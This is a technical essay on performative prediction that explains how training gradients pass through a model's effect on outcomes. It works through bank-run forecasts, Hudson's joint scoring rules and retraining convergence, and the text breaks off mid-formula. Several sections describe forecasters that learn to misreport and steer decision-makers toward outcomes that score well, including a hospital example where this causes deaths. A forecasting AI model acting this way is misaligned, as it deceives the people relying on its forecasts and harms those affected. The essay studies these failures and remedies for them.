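# Training gradients that pass through a model's effect on the world

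## How a training gradient can reach an outcome

A machine-learning model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer chooses a loss, a number that is low when the model's output is good, and changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the loss. In the textbook case, the loss compares the output with labels that somebody recorded beforehand, such as the word "cat" for a photograph or the fact that a borrower repaid an old loan. The model's output does not change these labels.

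In practice, a model's output often changes what happens next. Drivers who all follow the same recommended route congest it, savers who read that a bank may fail withdraw their money, and a robot's motor command moves the robot. When the loss depends on an outcome that the output affects, training can lower it by fitting the output better to the world as it is, or by using the output to change the world so that the output scores better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, call the first "learning" and the second "steering". Whether a training run steers depends on whether it uses any information about how the outcome responds to the output, obtained either from derivatives or by trying outputs and observing the results.

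### What a gradient passes through

The gradient is the list of the loss's derivatives, one for each parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly, so gradient descent moves every parameter a little the other way and repeats. For neural networks, software computes the gradient by backpropagation, which is the chain rule of calculus run from the end of the computation back to its start. If the loss L depends on a, a depends on b, and b depends on the parameter θ, then

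dL/dθ = dL/da × da/db × db/dθ

and backpropagation multiplies these factors one after another. It covers only the steps that are in the program and have derivatives. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, point out that backpropagation alone suffices only when the loss is a deterministic, differentiable function of the parameters. A saver's decision to empty an account is not a line in the program. The ordinary gradient therefore contains nothing about it, unless somebody writes a differentiable model of savers and puts it between the forecast and the loss.

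A developer can also cut an existing gradient path with a stop-gradient, which common programming libraries offer as a single function call. It keeps a quantity's value in the calculation but treats its derivative as zero. This leaves the loss unchanged but removes that path's contribution to the gradient.

To see what a cut removes, write z for the outcome and ℓ(z; θ) for the loss. The distribution of z depends on the model through the response map D(θ), which the literature on performative prediction (prediction that affects its own target) calls the distribution map. The expected loss is

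J(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

and θ appears in it twice, once in the loss and once in the distribution. Differentiating gives one term for each appearance. In the form that Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) derive in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, simplified slightly and with P(z; θ) for the probability of z:

∇J = E[∇ℓ(z; θ)] + E[ℓ(z; θ) ∇log P(z; θ)]

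The two expectations together make the full gradient. The first is the direct term, which accounts for changes in the output with outcomes held fixed. The second is the response term, which accounts for the output's effect on outcomes. If the labels are fixed, P does not depend on θ, so the response term is zero. Standard supervised training uses only the direct term, even when the model's output affects the labels.

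### One forecast, three answers

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate the problem with a newspaper's AI that forecasts a bank run. A simpler version, with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, is enough here. For each of many similar banks, the newspaper publishes a probability p of a run. Readers react, and the real probability becomes

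q(p) = 0.36 + 0.4p

Before the newspaper published anything, a situation that the formula represents by p = 0, runs hit 36 banks in a hundred.

The loss is the Brier score, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the run happens and 0 if it does not. Averaged over the two possibilities it is

L = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right-hand side measures how far the forecast p is from the true probability q. The second measures how uncertain the event itself is; it peaks at q = 0.5 and shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1. If q is fixed, only the first term can be reduced, and the best forecast is p = q. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper, meaning that an honest probability has a better expected score than any other report. This guarantee assumes that the report does not affect the event.

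Suppose first that the developer trains on the old records, from before any forecast was published. Runs happened 36% of the time, so training ends at p = 0.36, with an expected loss of 0.230 on those records. When the newspaper prints the forecast, the actual probability of a run rises to 0.36 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.504, and the expected loss rises to 0.271.

The natural fix is to collect fresh labels and retrain. The second model forecasts 0.504, which moves the real probability to 0.562, and the third model then forecasts 0.562. Each round closes 60% of the remaining gap to 0.60, and the forecasts converge there because q(0.60) = 0.60. Retraining does not always converge; that depends on how strongly the data react to the forecast. A developer who writes q(p) into the program and puts a stop-gradient on it also reaches 0.60, because with q held constant the derivative of L is 2(p − q), which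 is zero only where p = q. At 0.60 the forecast is accurate, and the loss is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.240.

Now remove the stop-gradient. Substituting q(p) into the loss gives

L = p² − 2pq + q = 0.2p² − 0.32p + 0.36

whose derivative, 0.4p − 0.32, is zero at p = 0.80. There q = 0.68 and the loss is 0.0144 + 0.2176 = 0.232.

| Training | Forecast p | Real probability q | Loss in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels recorded before any forecast | 0.36 | 0.504 | 0.271 |
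| Repeated retraining, or stop-gradient on q | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.240 |
| Full gradient | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.232 |

The last row has the best score, a forecast that is off by twelve percentage points, and eight more bank runs per hundred than the row above it. Splitting the derivative shows how training got there:

direct term: 2(p − q) = 1.2p − 0.72

response term: 0.4 × (1 − 2p) = 0.4 − 0.8p

At the honest forecast of 0.60, the direct term is zero and the response term is −0.08, so descent raises p. Once p exceeds q, the direct term pushes it back down, and at p = 0.80 the two terms cancel at +0.24 and −0.24. Compared with the honest forecast, this forecast adds 0.0144 to the loss through inaccuracy but removes 0.0224 because the event has become more predictable. Forecasting a run with certainty (p = 1) produces q = 0.76 and a loss of 0.240, the same loss as the honest forecast.

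*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) solves a general version of this case. In Chan's "drift" model, the true probability moves a fraction α of the way towards the forecast. With α = 0.4 and a starting probability of 0.6, this gives the same straight line as q(p), and his formula gives a best-scoring forecast of 0.80. Chan treats 0.6 as the probability before anyone forecasts, whereas in the newspaper example that probability is 0.36. This difference doesn't affect the algebra, but it does change how much harm an honest forecast does. Chan also found that the direction of the distortion depends on the event and the audience. Under drift, forecasts are too high for likely events and too low for unlikely ones. The pattern reverses if people react against confident forecasts, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home.

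The two resting places in the example have names. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that it itself brings about, with those data held fixed:

θ_PS minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over θ

Here Risk(θ, D) means the expected loss of model θ on data from D. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss once its effect on the data counts too:

θ_PO minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ

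The forecast 0.60 is stable and 0.80 is optimal. "Optimal" refers only to the loss, and the newspaper's readers would be right to prefer the stable forecast. Stability is also easier to check. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note, a developer can collect data under the current model, refit, and see whether another model fits that data better, whereas optimality depends on the data other models would have produced if deployed. A problem can have several stable points. Oesterheld and colleagues use a curved response in their bank example, which gives three stable points, at 10%, 60% and 90%, and each of those forecasts is accurate if the newspaper prints it.

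Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's split between learning and steering separates two effects of moving the forecast from 0.60 to 0.80. The learning part raises the loss by 0.040, because a forecast of 0.80 would have a loss of 0.280 on the data that the honest forecast produced (q = 0.60). The steering part lowers the loss by 0.048, because the new forecast shifts q from 0.60 to 0.68. The total loss therefore falls by 0.008.

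A stop-gradient removes that steering, but the forecast still influences the outcome. The stable forecast is accurate, yet there are 60 runs per hundred banks, up from 36. No update favoured a forecast for causing runs. The extra runs are a side effect of publishing any forecast to readers who react this way.

### Incentive and optimization pressure

A behaviour is incentivized if it would improve the measured score, whether or not training produces it. Optimization pressure is narrower, and means a training update that moves the parameters towards the behaviour because the behaviour improves the score.

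A stop-gradient can keep training from following an incentive without removing the incentive. Suppose the newspaper judges its model by the loss in use. At p = 0.60 there is an incentive to exaggerate, because a forecast of 0.80 would lower the loss from 0.240 to 0.232, whatever the training code looks like. With the stop-gradient, however, the update at 0.60 is exactly zero. More training won't move p towards the lower loss, because the update doesn't depend on how q reacts. Without the stop-gradient, the update includes q's reaction. The loss at 0.60 then falls at a rate of 0.08 per unit of p, so gradient descent raises p.

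Much of the theory of performative forecasting is about incentives. Chan shows that for any strictly proper scoring rule, under drift, the honest report is not even a local maximum of the expected reward unless the event's probability is 0, 0.5 or 1. Oesterheld and colleagues study which reports an expert who already maximizes expected score would choose. These results establish what a good enough optimizer would do with the score, but not whether a particular training process optimizes it, so they don't by themselves predict how every trained forecaster will behave. Even when the training gradient has no derivative through the outcome, training can still push a forecaster in other ways toward reports that raise its score by influencing the outcome.

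### Three ways to train on the response

The first is the pathwise estimator, which differentiates through the steps that produce the outcome. The outcome must be written as a differentiable function of the parameters and of some noise that does not depend on them, z = g(noise, θ). Backpropagation can then compute the gradient. In the example, the developer writes q(p) into the program and leaves out the stop-gradient. The resulting estimate is precise and takes little compute, and the developer does not need to publish any more forecasts after the fitting stage.

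Derivatives can't be observed in the world, so somebody has to supply the function, usually by fitting it to observations. Kehrenberg and colleagues list two errors that follow. There is a statistical error because the observations are finite, and a misspecification error because the true response may lie outside the family of functions that the developer considered. Even a small error in the slope can change where training stops. If the developer measures q correctly at the current forecast but estimates the slope of the response as 0.5 when it is 0.4, the estimated gradient is 0.2p − 0.22. This is negative for every possible p, so training raises the forecast until it reaches 1. With an estimate of 0.3, training stops at 0.70.

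Yes-or-no events cause another problem. A bank run either happens or does not, so a simulated bank run jumps from 0 to 1 as its probability passes some threshold, and the derivative of a jump is zero almost everywhere. A program that samples whether each bank run happens and differentiates through the sample will return only the direct term, with no warning. Schulman and colleagues state that the pathwise formula requires the loss to vary continuously with the parameters. The developer has to differentiate through the probability q(p) instead of the sampled event, or replace the event with a smooth approximation. Work on this problem continues, for instance in *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026).

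The score-function estimator does without derivatives of the world. The model emits outputs at random from a distribution π_θ, the world reacts to each, and the update weights the gradient of each output's log-probability by the loss that followed:

∇J = E[L × ∇log π_θ(output)]

Training makes outputs more frequent when they are followed by low losses. Suppose the newspaper's model prints 0.50 for half of the banks and 0.70 for the other half, and each bank's savers react to the number they see. The 0.50 forecasts lead to q = 0.56 and have an average loss of 0.250. The 0.70 forecasts lead to q = 0.64 and have an average loss of 0.234, so training shifts the model towards 0.70. If q had stayed at 0.60 for every bank, both forecasts would have had an average loss of 0.250, so the shift comes entirely from the savers' reaction. This happens even though the developer never wrote down q(p), estimated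 its slope or knew that savers react.

This holds beyond the toy case. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) works through the algebra for a model that acts over many steps. The log-probability of a whole sequence of events is a sum of three parts: the log-probability of the starting state, that of each action given its state, and that of each next state given the previous state and action. Only the action probabilities depend on the model's parameters, so the other terms disappear when the sum is differentiated, and the resulting formula has no term for the environment's dynamics. The estimate still includes the environment's reaction, because the reward for each sampled sequence is measured after the environment has reacted. Score-function training on real outcomes therefore estimates the full gradient, including the response term, without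 a model of the world.

Its drawback is noise. A single forecast of 0.70 has a loss of 0.09 if the run happens and 0.49 if it does not, with a standard deviation of about 0.19, while its average advantage over a forecast of 0.50 is only 0.016. The newspaper would have to print roughly 580 forecasts of 0.70 before the standard error of their average loss fell to half that advantage. Schulman and colleagues note that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of sampled quantities, and that subtracting a baseline such as the average loss reduces it substantially. They also note that pathwise gradients become the noisier ones when the loss is a very rough function of the parameters, as in long chains of events where small changes compound. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys both estimators and a less common third, the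 measure-valued estimator.

A developer can select among whole models without a gradient, by deploying several, comparing their live losses and keeping the model with the lowest. If three models forecast 0.36, 0.60 and 0.80, their live losses are 0.271, 0.240 and 0.232, so the developer keeps the third, which exaggerates. Each model may have been trained on fixed labels, with a gradient that doesn't include the readers' response. That response affects the live losses, and so which model the developer keeps. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines by playing them.

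The data from one deployment can help the developer choose which model to try next. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that the developer sees the data that a model brought about and can work out how every other model would have scored on them. After printing 0.60, the newspaper can calculate that 0.80 would have had a loss of 0.280 on the same banks. If it also knows that moving a forecast by 0.20 shifts the real probability by at most 0.08, then the true loss of 0.80 lies between 0.232 and 0.328. That range extends below 0.240, the loss from printing 0.60, so 0.80 is worth trying.

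Given a correct response map and enough trials, all three methods move toward p = 0.80. Making the outcome differentiable changes how noisy the updates are, what errors a fitted model introduces and how many trials the developer must run on real people, but it doesn't change the objective. A developer who replaces a differentiable simulator with trials on live outcomes is still estimating the response term, only by a different method. To remove the term, the developer has to break the link between output and outcome in the training signal, for example with a stop-gradient or with labels that predate the output.

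### The route that language models take

Current training of language models on outcomes uses the score-function estimator. Shen and colleagues trace the main algorithms, from REINFORCE (the basic version) through PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) to GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), to the same expected reward and log-probability formula. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) describes the popular recipe for mathematics and coding, which is to sample a group of answers to one problem, give each a reward of 1 or 0 for correctness, and adjust the model with PPO or GRPO. GRPO compares each answer's reward with those of the rest of its group, so a problem on which every answer earns the same reward produces no update. PPO and GRPO depart from the pure formula by limiting the size of each update, and PPO usually also relies on a learned estimate of future reward, which lowers the noise but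 can add bias.

The response term contributes little for a mathematics problem, because the correct answer does not depend on what the model writes. It contributes more for agents that use tools over many turns, because the reward depends partly on the state of the environment after each action.

Forecasting is the closest real counterpart to the newspaper. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, contrasts supervised fine-tuning, which fits forecasts to labelled targets, with reinforcement learning on the expected reward of sampled attempts. The use of reinforcement learning does not by itself determine whether training can reward steering the outcome. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with a variant of GRPO and five proper scoring rules, including the Brier score, on questions from news events that had already resolved. *AlphaBet*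 (2026) also rewards forecasting agents with the negative Brier score on resolved questions. Both use score-function training, and in both the outcomes are fixed labels that no forecast can affect, so the response term is zero.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on live events. Every evening the system collects questions, and a language-model agent searches the web and states a probability. The system stores the whole attempt and looks up the answer a day later to compute the reward. Three open-source models improved in accuracy and calibration over successive rounds. One sample question is about the next day's highest temperature in Dallas, which a forecast cannot affect. If such a system published forecasts that could influence the events they predict, the reward would depend on that influence.

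Even then, a detail of the algorithm could remove most of the response term by accident. In *FutureWorld*, all the sampled forecasts for a question share its single real outcome. Suppose a group method compares forecasts of 0.50 and 0.70 for the same bank, and the newspaper prints one of the two at random. The real probability averages 0.60, so the two forecasts have the same expected loss. The forecast of 0.70 loses the advantage of 0.016 it had when each forecast had its own bank, because the printed forecast's effect on the event moves both scores together and the comparison subtracts it. Schulman and colleagues' theorem on baselines does not cover this case, because a baseline is safe only if the output has no influence on it. Here, breaking that rule has almost the same effect as a stop-gradient.

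## A forecaster trained through the decision it informs

A forecast often changes events through a single decision. For example, a hospital might use a patient's predicted risk to choose a treatment, which affects whether the patient survives. If a developer can write the choice as a differentiable formula, the training gradient can pass through it, and the forecaster learns from what its forecasts make the decision-maker do. Rubi Hudson, an economist at the University of Toronto, tested this with a small simulated decision-maker. The result depends on a gap in the usual argument for honest forecasting.

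### Why honesty pays only when the event stays put

A scoring rule gives a forecaster points according to the forecast and what then happened. The Brier loss is one such rule with its sign reversed. For a yes-or-no event, every proper rule corresponds to a convex (upward-bending) curve G. The height G(q) is the expected score of an honest forecast when the true probability is q. Reporting p selects the straight line that touches the curve at p, and the expected score is the height of that line at q:

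S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p) × (q − p)

where g is the slope of G. A convex curve never falls below its tangent lines, so no report can beat G(q), and the report p = q reaches it. If the curve bends everywhere, no other report does.

This argument treats q as given. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956 and that most later work on scoring rules shares it. If the report changes q, a forecaster can also gain by moving q to where the curve is higher, which under the Brier and logarithmic rules is towards certainty.

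Write f(p) for the probability of the event after forecast p. The derivative of the expected score, in the two-outcome form of a lemma by Oesterheld and colleagues, is

g′(p) × (f(p) − p) + f′(p) × g(p)

The first term is the direct term and the second is the response term. The direct term is zero when the forecast is accurate. The response term is zero there only if the event does not react to small changes in the forecast at that point or the curve is flat there. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this has probability zero for response maps drawn at random from a broad class of smooth maps. An accurate forecast strictly between 0 and 1 therefore almost never scores best.

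### How large the error gets

Setting the derivative to zero gives the size of the error at the best-scoring forecast:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p) / g′(p)

The error equals the strength of the response multiplied by the ratio of the curve's slope to its curvature. For the Brier rule, that ratio is p − 0.5, which gives the newspaper's error of twelve points (0.4 × 0.3). Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, for any number of outcomes, a version of the same product is an upper bound on the error. A further bound, on the distance from the accurate forecast, divides by one minus the strength of the response, so it grows quickly as the event's probability gets closer to moving one for one with the forecast.

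The formula also suggests that a designer can reduce the error by choosing a curve with a small slope relative to its curvature. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential slope, g(p) = e^(Kp), for which the ratio is 1/K everywhere. If the designer knows an upper limit on the strength of the response, they can make the error as small as they want by choosing a large enough K. With K = 40, the newspaper's best-scoring forecast drops from 0.80 to about 0.62, and the real probability is about 0.61. Chan also constructs a class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in his two-outcome model.

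The exponential rule penalizes misreports very unevenly. With K = 40, it penalizes the same small misreport nearly 800 times as heavily when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is one-half. Paying a human expert by this rule would require enormous payments in one range and pennies in the other, and a model trained on it might learn very little about events near even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that the disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

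With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response map of a given strength. A two-outcome forecast can only be too high or too low, but with three outcomes an error can also shift probability between outcomes without changing G. The proof uses a response map in which such an error moves the true probabilities to where G is higher, so the false forecast scores better than any nearly accurate one. For weak responses, the smallest error that a rule can guarantee shrinks at best in proportion to the strength of the response.

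To see how large the errors typically are, Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random linear response maps over five outcomes and computed the forecast with the best expected Brier score for each. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the remaining 948, the average distance between the forecast and the true distribution was 0.100, about the same as putting one outcome seven percentage points too high and another seven too low. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the runs exceeded 0.138. The error correlated with the strength of the response (0.31) and somewhat more with how far the accurate forecast lay from equal odds on all five outcomes (0.41). These are the forecasts a perfect optimizer would choose, not ones a network learned, and real response maps need not resemble random linear ones.

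Performatively stable forecasts avoid this error. Oesterheld and colleagues show that under any strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is accurate, which makes it a fixed point where f(p) = p. Retraining can lead close to such points, and so can a prediction market in which each trader is small. Learning a table of the average score after each possible forecast and picking the highest entry leads away from them, because this method counts the forecast's influence on the outcome as a benefit.

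Accuracy alone does not determine which outcome the forecaster brings about. In the curved bank-run example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate, but the Brier loss is 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at the other two. The exponential rule, which makes the best-scoring forecast nearly accurate, would favour 90%, the forecast that leads to the most bank runs. Training with the response held fixed can also end at 90%, depending on the starting point.

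### One forecast for each action

If a forecast affects events only through somebody's decision, the decision-maker, whom this literature calls the principal, can keep forecasts from influencing what they predict by asking what would happen under each available action. The probability of death with extra care, for example, does not depend on what anybody forecasts about it. However, the forecasts still affect which action the principal takes, and only the forecast for that action can be compared with an outcome.

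*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm. A principal wants a good outcome, which has a probability of 50% under action A and 25% under action B. The predictor's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Honest forecasts lead the principal to choose A, for an expected score of −0.69. If the predictor instead reports 20% for A, the principal chooses B, and the predictor's honest forecast for B has an expected score of −0.56, because B's outcome is easier to predict. The false forecast for A is never scored because the principal doesn't try A, and the principal's chance of a good outcome halves.

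Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that changing the scoring formula does not solve this. If the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric rule (one that ignores which outcomes the principal likes) for a single predictor guarantees an honest forecast for the best action. Hudson discusses two earlier workarounds. The principal can choose at random, giving every action some chance, but must then know the exact probabilities used and sometimes take terrible actions. Or the principal can reward the predictor in proportion to the benefit received, which requires specifying what counts as a benefit.

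### Training through the choice

Hudson's simulation has eight actions, eight outcomes and eight numbers that describe the context. A neural network with random, fixed parameters supplies the true outcome probabilities for each action in each context. The predictor, another network, learns to forecast them. The principal has a randomly generated utility function, uses the forecasts to calculate the expected utility U of each action, and chooses by softmax, a formula that gives every action some probability and better-looking actions more:

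π_a = exp(U_a) / Σ_b exp(U_b)

If C_a is the cross-entropy of the forecast for action a, meaning its expected logarithmic loss, the expected loss is

L = Σ_a π_a × C_a

Hudson ran the gradient through both factors. The direct term, Σ π_a ∇C_a, makes each forecast more accurate, with more weight on the actions that the principal is likely to choose. The derivative of the softmax supplies the response term:

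Σ_a π_a × (C_a − L) × ∇U_a

Gradient descent makes an action look worse to the principal if its forecast has an above-average loss (C_a − L is positive), and better if the loss is below average.

The example with A and B shows that this happens even when the predictor starts out honest. The good outcome has a utility of 1 and the bad one 0. At honest forecasts, the direct term is zero, but the response term is +0.032 on A's apparent utility and −0.032 on B's. The next update therefore makes the predictor understate A and overstate B.

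A forecast can have a high loss because the outcome is hard to predict or because the forecast is bad, and the response term does not distinguish between these causes. Hudson observed the distortion compounding for this reason. The less accurate the forecast for an action, the more strongly the response term pushes to keep the principal away from that action, and it also pushes against corrections that would make the action more attractive. The direct term could correct the error, but its weight falls as the principal chooses the action less often.

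Hudson measured accuracy in two ways, once weighted by the principal's choices and once with all eight actions counted equally. Training through the choice improved choice-weighted accuracy more than any other method did, but accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The principal's utility stopped rising at about the time the two measures diverged, and it remained lower than with the zero-sum remedy described below. A developer who checked only the forecasts that could be compared with an outcome would have rated this model the most accurate of the group.

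In another experiment, Hudson started with a predictor that had already learned to steer the principal and removed the gradient through the principal's choice. The principal still acted on the forecasts, but the update treated the choice probabilities as constants. Steering declined and utility recovered. Since the principal, the outcomes and the starting parameters stayed the same, this is good evidence that the removed gradient had been sustaining the steering. The change removed only the optimization pressure to steer. Hudson describes it as removing the incentive, but a predictor that steered towards easy cases would still score better in use.

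### Two predictors in competition

Hudson's own remedy scores two or more predictors against each other. For two, each one's score is

own score on the chosen action − the other's score on the chosen action

The two predictors' rewards always sum to zero. If an action is easy to predict, both predictors score well on it and the advantage cancels out. A predictor can gain only by being more accurate than the other about whatever the principal does.

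The proof first shows that each predictor has an expected score of zero in any equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only its own forecasts. It then rules out two kinds of false forecast, assuming that the principal considers only the most favourable forecast received for each action.

If a forecast makes some action look better than the best action really is, the principal chooses an overrated action. The other predictor can then report the truth about that action without changing the choice, since the principal still goes by the inflated forecast. The truthful predictor outscores the other and earns more than zero, so this was not an equilibrium. If a predictor instead understates the best action, the other can report it honestly, which leads the principal to choose it, and the honest predictor again scores higher. In the example, a predictor that reports 20% for A when the other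 honestly reports 50% loses by 0.22 points on average. So in every equilibrium, the principal takes the best action and has honest forecasts for it.

Forecasts for actions not taken can remain wrong, because honesty about them doesn't reduce the forecaster's reward but may not increase it either. Hudson also proves that any symmetric rule with the desired property must have this zero-sum form and concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

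The proof assumes that all predictors have access to the true probabilities. If one has better information than the other about a particular action, its expected advantage is larger for that action, so it can gain by getting the principal to take it. Hudson lists relaxing this assumption as future work and considers the problem less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model.

The experiments used one model in both roles. In the "exact" version, the predictor competes with a frozen copy that makes identical forecasts. The difference in scores is zero for every action, so changing the principal's choice doesn't affect the loss, and only the direct term remains. Hudson found that this version did behave like training with the gradient cut. Accuracy on both measures improved throughout training and utility kept rising, which shows roughly what cutting the gradient from the start would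 do.

The other version used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to obtain two slightly different forecasts. It removed existing steering faster and more completely than the cut did, and led to higher utility for the principal. The reason is uncertain. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024), a preprint reporting the same experiments, suggested that the principal tried a wider range of actions. The 2025 version suggests instead that small disagreements between the forecasts free a stuck gradient, because whichever forecast is more accurate about a neglected action gains if the principal chooses it. The dropout version's advantage was statistically significant over the cut but not over the exact version, even though the cut and the exact version have nearly the same gradient.

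### A threshold that passes no gradient

In Hudson's motivating example, the decision changes abruptly at a threshold. An intensive-care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, mortality is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast above 70% therefore leads to 20% mortality, and a forecast of 70% or less leads to 90%, so no single forecast is accurate.

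Mortality jumps at the 70% threshold and is constant on either side, so backpropagation returns only the direct term even if the developer includes the hospital's rule in the program. Training lowers the forecast when it is above 70%, because enough patients survive, and raises it when it is below 70%, because enough die, so the forecast keeps crossing the threshold. With small steps and the Brier loss, it spends about two-sevenths of its time above 70%, and average mortality is 70%.

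The incentive is still large. A forecast of exactly 70% does not trigger the extra care and has a Brier loss of 0.13, while one just above 70% triggers it and has a loss of 0.41. The best-scoring forecast is therefore 70%, which causes the highest possible mortality. Gradient descent does not settle there, but a search over forecasts would, and score-function training could, because it compares losses on both sides of the threshold. Smoothing the threshold would bring the danger back under ordinary backpropagation, which would then settle slightly below 70%, where the pull towards accuracy balances the gain from withholding care.

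Asking for separate forecasts with and without extra care does not help if a single predictor maximizes its score. The best-scoring pair of forecasts is 90% without extra care and something higher with it. Extra care then looks harmful, so the hospital withholds it, and the 90% forecast proves accurate.

| Forecasts for this type of patient | Mortality | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single forecast, gradient descent: moves around 70% | 70% on average | 0.21 |
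| Single forecast with the best score: 70% | 90% | 0.13 |
| Best-scoring pair: 90% without extra care, more with it | 90% | 0.09 |
| Honest pair: 90% without extra care, 20% with it | 20% | 0.16 |

The honest pair saves the most patients but scores worse than either score-maximizing arrangement, because outcomes are harder to predict at a 20% risk than at a 90% risk. If two predictors competed, an honest forecast about extra care would beat a false one, and the hospital would give the care.

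### From eight actions to real decisions

Hudson deliberately passed the gradient through the principal's choice because this was the simplest way to produce steering in a small simulation. The experiment therefore shows what training does once that path exists, but it doesn't measure how often developers create one. The program also contained the principal's exact decision rule and the true outcome probabilities for all eight actions. A hospital sees how a patient fares only under the treatment given, so a developer there would have to estimate the results of the other treatments as well as the doctors' behaviour. Errors in either estimate would change what the forecaster learns.

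The simulated principal also never learns from outcomes, and applies the same softmax to the forecasts however badly they have misled it. Doctors who sometimes gave extra care against the forecast would notice how many patients survived. The simulated principal does try every action occasionally, but the loss gives rarely chosen actions little weight. Dividing each observed loss by the probability of the action taken would remove the reward for steering, provided that the principal knew those probabilities.

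The direction of the effect holds more generally than its size. The response term above has the same form for any number of actions, as long as the principal chooses by softmax, and it can arise even when the predictor is well trained. In Hudson's robustness checks, it made no major difference to pretrain on historical data, replace the logarithmic score with the Brier score, or average the forecasts instead of taking the most favourable one. The harm to the principal depends on whether the predictable actions are also the good ones. In Hudson's simulation they partly were, since actions with higher utility tended to have more concentrated outcomes. In the intensive-care example, predictability conflicts with good care, because the easiest patients to forecast are those who receive no extra care, nine in ten of whom die.

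## Models that learn how the data respond to them

Hudson could pass a gradient through the principal's choice because he had programmed the principal. A bank that scores loan applicants doesn't know its response map and sees only the data that arrive after it deploys a model. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues founded the study of this problem and asked what happens when a developer simply keeps retraining. Other researchers then worked out how to estimate the response term from past deployments and follow the full gradient. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's later overview of the field is also titled *Performative Prediction*.

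### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues measure the strength of the reaction by ε, the sensitivity of the response map. If the parameters of two models differ by a distance d, the data distributions they produce differ by at most ε × d. The distance between distributions is the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other. In the newspaper example, raising the forecast by 0.10 raises the probability of a run by 0.04, so ε = 0.4. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) points out that when people adjust their own data to suit a model, sensitivity grows as the data become easier to manipulate.

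The main theorem also requires the loss to curve upwards at a rate of at least γ everywhere (strong convexity) and its gradient to change at a rate of at most β when the data or the parameters change (smoothness). One round of retraining then multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most εβ/γ. If ε is below γ/β, this factor is less than one, and retraining converges to a single stable point. For the Brier loss, γ and β are both 2, so the newspaper's factor is 0.4 and each round closed 60% of the remaining gap to the forecast of 0.60.

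If any one of these conditions is missing, retraining can fail. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the loss is convex but not strongly convex, and retraining jumps between the two ends of the parameter range forever, however weak the reaction is. They also simulated a lender, using real credit records of 18,357 people and a reaction they wrote themselves. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the reaction was weak and diverged when it was strong.

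A second theorem says how far a stable model can be from an optimal one. The distance is at most

2 × L × ε / γ

where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. For the newspaper, this limit is 0.40, and the actual distance between the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.80 is half that. A developer facing a weak reaction can therefore retrain and end up close to the optimum without ever modelling the reaction.

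The limit can also be too wide to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case that shows this, given here with simple numbers. The outcome is z = 0.75θ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2. Each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, so θ shrinks to 0. But once the outcome responds to θ, the loss is −0.25θ², which is highest at 0, so retraining converges to the worst model available even though all the conditions for convergence hold.

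### Why retraining misses the response term

Each refit treats the data from the previous model as fixed, so it uses only the direct term. The next refit fits the changed data, but no update includes the rate at which the data change with the model.

In another example from Miller and colleagues, the two terms have opposite signs. Suppose outcomes z scatter around 3θ and the loss is ½(z − θ)². The loss in use is lowest at θ = 0. At θ = 1, the direct term is −2, the response term is +6, and the full gradient is +4, so full-gradient descent moves θ towards 0. Retraining instead sets θ to the average of the latest outcomes each time, which moves it from 1 to 3 to 9.

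### Performative gradient descent

Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, estimate the missing term from the record of earlier deployments. They assume that the developer knows the general shape of the data distribution, for instance a normal distribution, but not how its mean depends on the model. Their algorithm first makes a few updates with the direct term alone, to build up a record. It then repeats these steps:

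1. Deploy the current model, collect a sample of the data that result, and compute the sample mean.
2. Average the gradient of the loss over the sample. This is the direct term.
3. Compare the current parameters and mean with those of earlier deployments, and fit by least squares how fast the mean moves as the parameters move.
4. Combine this slope with the losses in the sample to get the response term.
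5. Add the two terms and update the model.

For normally distributed data with mean μ and a fixed covariance Σ, the response term in step 4 is

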